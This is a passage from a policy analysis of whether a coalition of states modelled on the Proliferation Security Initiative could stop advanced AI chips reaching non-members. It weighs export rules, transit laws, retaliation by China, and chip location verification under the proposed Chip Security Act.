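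In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

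1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

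The rule relies on the data centre's customer records and its wish to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and it gives nobody a reason to stop a ship. Remote access is easier for governments to restrict in one respect, because the provider can cut off a customer overnight, whereas the United States cannot get back a server that has reached Shenzhen.

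## Whether a club of states could stop AI hardware reaching non-members

An interdiction club is a group of states that agree to stop certain shipments to states outside the group, without waiting for a universal treaty. The PSI is such a club for weapons goods. Searches of the web and research archives found no published proposal to copy it for AI chips. The case for and against one is therefore an inference from the PSI's record, how chips are sold and smuggled, and a few similar proposals.

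### The nearest proposals

Most proposals for such a club would deny chips to outsiders at the point of sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international agency would certify how each country regulates its most powerful AI systems, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Governments would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add custody records and random audits. Lawfare published a related plan for the United States and its allies called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes a club whose members would follow common safety rules and jointly restrict what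 non-members can get.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest to interdiction. MIRI wants governments to halt work on AI that would be much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members would give a joint technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for its approval. The body would normally refuse sales to non-members.

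The draft also allows "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", meaning sets of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It lists this with sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Its precedents for these measures include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites. It does not mention the PSI among these precedents, or among those for refusing to sell chips to outsiders.

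An earlier version was closer in spirit to the PSI. Under *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It, members promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in non-member states. MIRI's *Summary* explains that signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. A government could decline to join an operation, much as PSI states can, but could not obstruct it.

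If a club formed today, the state outside it would be China, which makes its own AI chips and is a major trading partner of almost every government that might join. Under MIRI's draft agreement, China would be a founder, and the outsiders would be whichever states refused to sign. They would probably have fewer chips of their own and less power to retaliate. But that agreement does not exist, and Scher and colleagues themselves say governments lack the political will for it.

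### What a club would have going for it

AI chips come from far fewer places than nuclear equipment does. Khan could have centrifuge casings made in an ordinary Malaysian workshop, but no such workshop could make an AI chip like the H200. Belfield found that each type of dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the processors need.

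The governments whose ports and airports matter most for stopping AI hardware already know one another through the PSI, which Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have all endorsed. A customs officer who has practised finding centrifuge parts would need little extra training to find a branded server. The server also has a serial number, and the manufacturer should know who first bought it.

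A club could also act faster than the existing export control groups. The main one for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments agree on a common list of goods to license. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that adding an item needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in less time. Wassenaar's founding document also says that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, whereas a club could be aimed at China.

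### What stands against it

If so few companies make the chips, governments can control sales before any shipment sets out, so the concentration of supply supports licensing at least as much as interdiction. That concentration also ends quickly, because one distributor can sell to hundreds of resellers. Even the manufacturer can be deceived. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Searching ships would have done little to stop this, since TSMC thought its customer was legitimate.

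Interdiction also requires a warning before the goods arrive, and investigators of chip smuggling have seldom had one. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation over a mobile network, reviews recent American cases in which servers allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In each case, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Officials had time to telephone the BBC China's owner while the ship was at sea, but a cargo flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes about four hours, so the warning would usually have to come before the plane was loaded.

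Other countries may also not accept the club's aim. Libya had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and hardly any government defended its right to secret centrifuges, whereas China has made no promise to do without powerful computers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the nuclear comparison makes governments too confident that they can control its spread and draws attention away from its economic uses. This objection is strongest against today's controls, which would keep chips from China's hospitals and shops as well as its army. It is weaker against an agreement that bans only very large training runs and lets members use chips for everything else.

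Opponents of the controls add that buyers who cannot get American chips will find other chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted in 1998 to treat American satellites as munitions recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

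The satellite case is a fair warning but an imperfect comparison, because European companies could already build good satellites, whereas Huawei cannot buy ASML's best machines. Even before the October 2022 controls, Beijing wanted to replace American chips with Chinese ones, so the controls can't explain all of Huawei's growth. Still, seizing an Nvidia chip matters a little less with each extra chip Huawei makes.

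### Which laws could hold a crate

No treaty bans AI chips, and the PSI's principles and boarding agreements cover weapons-related goods, so a port or airport can hold servers bound for a commercial data centre only under its country's law.

The American foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and CSIS reads it as now covering effectively every chip in the world. An American court can therefore punish a trader in Dubai who breaks the rule, if the authorities catch him. But officers in Dubai enforce Emirati law, and an American licensing rule does not by itself let them search a shipment.

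American allies have narrower export control laws than the United States. They can generally add goods to their own control lists, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 for chipmaking machines, but according to CSIS, their rules on particular buyers and uses mostly cover WMD and military programmes.

| Place | What it could use | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU countries | National lists of extra controlled goods, for reasons of public security | No list of banned buyers outside sanctions law |
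| Japan | National list under a trade law of 1949 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only WMD and certain military uses |
| South Korea | National list and some restrictions on buyers | Powers over buyers narrower than the American ones |
| Taiwan | Some advanced-chip controls that apply to all of China | No equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods |
| Malaysia | A permit rule for American AI chips, including those in transit | Officials must know what is in the crate |

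Taiwan has gone further since that study, adding Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. But CSIS still seems right that allies who have not followed Washington often have the legal power to do so but lack the staff or the will.

Goods in transit are harder to stop than exports, because a country may not consider them its responsibility. EU law lets member states stop listed dual-use goods in transit if the goods may be meant for WMD, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. AI hardware bound for a cloud company in Shenzhen would not obviously meet either condition.

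Malaysia's permit rule is the most useful model. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, and told traders to notify it at least 30 days ahead. The rule rests on a 2010 strategic trade law, passed after Malaysian police had concluded that SCOPE broke no law. Smugglers now have to name a buyer to apply for a permit, and customs officers have grounds to keep chips shipped without one. The rule still depends on enforcement, which is difficult because few smugglers label their shipments as AI chips.

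Singapore's government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up. PSI members can similarly use a lesser offence as grounds to stop a suspect shipment. Nearly every chip smuggler lies to a supplier or a customs office, so fraud law may cover more cases than export law.

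A state that stops a shipment also needs legal authority to keep it, as Spain found with the So San. Unlike Libya, a Chinese company that had paid for H200 servers and broken no Chinese law could challenge the seizure in the port state's courts. Unless that state's law allows confiscation, a judge might order the servers' release, perhaps with compensation for the delay.

### Agreeing on the target

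Smuggled H200s are the same chips as legal ones. In December 2025, two months after Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling chips that included H200s, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal.

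Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Beijing also had doubts about the trade, and press reports in January 2026 described Chinese customs officers turning H200s away.

Since the change of policy, finding H200s addressed to Shanghai does not prove that the shipment is illegal. An airport officer has to find out whether the crate has a licence, and only the exporter and the Commerce Department would know for sure. Officials in Taranto did not have to check for a licence, because none could have made Libya's centrifuges legal.

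A government that holds a Chinese company's servers at Washington's request takes a political risk, and would look foolish if Washington licensed the same chips a few months later. American policy has changed direction often enough to make this a reasonable fear. The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have extended chip licensing to countries around the world. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, in March 2026 the administration was considering another rule, under which licences would depend on how much computing power a company wanted, but withdrew it before publication. The same month, the Commerce Department launched a programme to promote exports of American AI.

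Congress may make US policy on which chips to restrict more stable. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill, would give Congress more say over sales of advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But a US law would not bind allies any more than a presidential announcement does, and they would want some say in what they were asked to stop.

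An agreement that included China would settle part of this. Under the MIRI draft, any shipment the joint body has not approved is a violation, whoever is buying, so an officer would need to check only one record. The members would still argue over the limits. A threshold of 16 H100s is only two ordinary servers, and the average illicit shipment C4ADS found was about half that size.

### One open airport

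Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets for chips going to China. Both had endorsed the PSI years earlier. Their endorsement evidently did not stop the chip trade, although the PSI's commitments had never covered it.

Even if both became strict, smugglers could go elsewhere. Suppose a server is worth V, the cooperating airports catch a share p of smuggled servers, and it costs d more per server to go through a country that doesn't check. The smuggler will choose the cheaper option, so the club adds at most this much to his expected cost:

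extra cost = the smaller of pV and d

If a smuggler sends a $250,000 server through guarded airports with a 25% chance of seizure, his expected loss is $62,500. If a detour around those airports costs $10,000, he will take it, and the club will have raised his costs by 4% of the server's price. Doubling the number of seizures at the guarded airports would not affect him, because he no longer uses them.

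This is the weakness Belcher saw in the PSI's coverage, and it is worse for chips, since air freight is cheap compared with their value. But a club for AI chips could respond in a way the PSI can't, because its members would control the supply. If a country refused to check outgoing cargo, the producers' governments could require a licence for every large sale there, or block such sales. The detour would then cost smugglers much more, because they would first have to get the servers into the unguarded country.

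The open route would also become easier to detect. A small country that bought ten times as many servers as its data centres could hold would attract attention, as the buyer in the Super Micro case eventually did. Smugglers could respond by spreading their orders over several countries, though each new country would require new front companies and involve more people who might expose the scheme.

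Threatening to withhold chips would lead some countries to turn to Huawei and would punish honest buyers. Singapore and the UAE want chips for their own data centres, which gives them a reason to cooperate, but they would resent being treated as suspects after years of helping with the PSI.

A club would achieve little without Taiwan, which makes most of the chips and many of the servers. But few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China objects when it joins international bodies. A chip club would probably have to let Taiwan help without formally joining, as the PSI does. A treaty with China as a founder would need a different arrangement, and it isn't clear that Beijing and Taipei could both accept one.

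### What China could do in return

Libya could do little to punish Germany or Italy for the loss of its centrifuge parts, but China is the largest trading partner of both Singapore and Malaysia. In 2022, as the Netherlands moved closer to American export controls, China's ambassador there warned that "this will not be without consequences", CSIS reports. China has since expanded its legal powers to carry out such threats. Its newer export rules let it single out particular countries, list banned buyers and control goods made abroad, much like the American ones.

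China has also used its control of supplies as leverage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned that they would run out of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. That October China also announced controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, that would have covered foreign products containing these metals. It suspended those controls for a year as part of a truce with Washington.

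Neither dispute began with a seized cargo, but both suggest that smaller members would be more exposed to retaliation for a seizure. The United States could bargain for a truce, while a smaller member that acted on an American tip might face the retaliation alone, which could discourage its neighbours from making similar seizures.

China's response would depend on how a member stops the cargo. Beijing can ignore a fraud charge against a local trader, which is an ordinary police matter. Boarding a Chinese ship on the high seas is an insult that would probably force it to respond, and in 2026 it has complained about seizures of other countries' tankers. This is another reason not to use navies. Beijing might not object to every seizure, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and a seizure helps Huawei.

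Under the MIRI draft, members agree not to treat a proportionate seizure as a provocation or take reprisals for it. That could restrain the United States and China from retaliating against each other, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, so a large non-member such as India or Russia could still retaliate. The draft justifies its last-resort measures as self-defence, including pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would reject that justification for seizing computers. The United States and China could together ask the Security Council to authorise seizures, but they would have to persuade the other permanent members not to veto the request.

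### Licences, inspections and chips that report where they are

Governments have other ways to keep chips from reaching unauthorised users. Officials can refuse to license a sale to a doubtful buyer, and after delivery, inspectors can check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify where chips are and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do either.

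Avellar and Grunewald compared methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The first three columns give their ratings. The last column is an inference about what each method would add to a cargo search.

| Method | Effectiveness | How intrusive | Use for stopping cargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Can expose a false destination before departure |
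| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Too late for that shipment, but can block the next |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | As above, and easier to fake |
| Asking the buyer to send back random chips | High | Relatively invasive | As above |
| Measuring how fast a chip replies | High | Not invasive | Little while the chip is in a crate |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls on a small budget. The administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough, so they want exporters and accredited auditors to do much of the checking. They also want inspectors to check that machines run, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors dummy machines.

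#### How a delay reveals a location

The last method in the table is the one most likely to change the need for interdiction. Satellite signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls. Instead, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds there and back, the chip can be no further away than:

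300 km × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

A landmark in Singapore could confirm in this way that a chip was near the Malaysian data centre it was sold to. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which stops a smuggler from having another machine in Malaysia answer for it.

A smuggler can make a chip seem further away than it is by slowing its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A congested network can also slow the reply, and a chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. A government with good engineers might eventually extract a key, but doing that for thousands of chips would be slow.

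#### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require something like this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose timed signals or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site.

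Rehman, who says she is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a buyer might have time to move hardware around before one. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used advance notice of audits to prepare their dummies. The Act could therefore be strong or weak, depending on which mechanism the department picks.

The chip industry has called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account should be treated with some caution, but the method does use security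 features that AI chips already have.

Some critics fear that location checks will become a way to spy on or disable customers' machines. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, answers that the bill's text forbids reading it as a demand for kill switches or backdoors. That should reassure foreign buyers, but it also limits the Act, because a chip that reported its location as Shenzhen would keep working there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a report whose co-authors include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed chips that could disable their main functions after crossing a forbidden border. Such chips would make a stolen server nearly worthless, but few foreign governments would want to rely on them for essential services such as hospitals.

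The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to put it into the final defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

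#### A backstop

With these methods, interdiction would play a smaller part than it does in the PSI. The PSI has to intercept cargo because no government can license Khan's workshops or locate a centrifuge remotely. With chips, governments can screen the buyer before shipment and check the data centre afterwards. Timed signals reveal little while the servers are in a warehouse or on a plane, so customs officers could help at that stage.

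Officials would also get better tips. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia receives 200 servers in March and none has answered a signal by May. Those servers may already be in China, but officials could hold the reseller's next order at the airport until he explained. Evidence in this trade usually comes too late to stop the shipment it concerns, so using it to decide whether to hold the next one would work best against repeat offenders.

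Interdiction would matter more if the Commerce Department chose weak audits or smugglers learned to defeat the signals. It would also matter for chips sold before any such rule took effect. Even in these cases, it would mainly be useful for gathering evidence against sellers, which takes only a few good seizures.

### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a group of states concerned with AI hardware, called Pax Silica. It launched the group in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres less dependent on China. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. India joined although it has never endorsed the PSI. Malaysia was not among the early signatories.

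Pax Silica, like the PSI, rests on a non-binding declaration, and its members say they want to protect sensitive technology. But the declaration is mostly about investment and supply. It gives nobody the power to hold cargo and sets out no procedure for asking another member to do so. No enforcement role has emerged publicly since. Members could add one without a treaty, but some might object because they joined to attract data centres, not to police China's imports.

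The Chip Security Act might be another starting point. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents it as a model for "trusted trade" with partner countries. If several governments required the same location checks, they could share the results, so a server that disappeared from Malaysia would also set off an alert in Singapore.

### The least a club would need

A club built on the PSI's pledge alone would fail, because few members have a law against the cargo and an officer could not tell a smuggled server from a licensed one. It would need at least the following:

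- **A list and a register.** Members would agree which chips and quantities to control. A shared register would show each chip's serial number, its buyer and where it may go, so that an officer could get an answer within an hour or two. American licences for China would have to be in it.
- **A law in every hub.** Each member would require permits for exports, transshipment and transit, as Malaysia does. Customs officers would need the power to hold a suspect crate for a few days, to confiscate it if someone had lied about it, and to compensate the owner if the suspicion was wrong.
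- **People who answer the phone.** The contact point should be in customs or the air cargo police, at all hours. A diplomat who replies the next morning is too late for a four-hour flight.
- **The right members.** On the supply side these are the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, along with other places that assemble servers. Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE are the most important hubs. Large sales to hubs outside the club would need a licence, which would make staying out expensive.
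- **Duties for sellers.** Nvidia, the server builders and their distributors would report suspicious orders and check where chips are after delivery. Most of the useful tips would come from them.
- **A promise to share the cost of retaliation.** Members could agree to lend one another scarce materials or respond to trade threats together. The first small country to lose an export market would otherwise probably be the last to help.
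- **A record of every request.** It would show how each one ended, so that members could judge the club's results better than anyone can judge the PSI's.

Such a club would not need warships, boarding agreements or a body that votes on each seizure, but someone would have to run the register. Today the US Commerce Department could run it, if the other members trusted the department with their companies' sales records. In an agreement that included China, neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other keep the register, so a joint body would have to run it, and the register would have to include Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.
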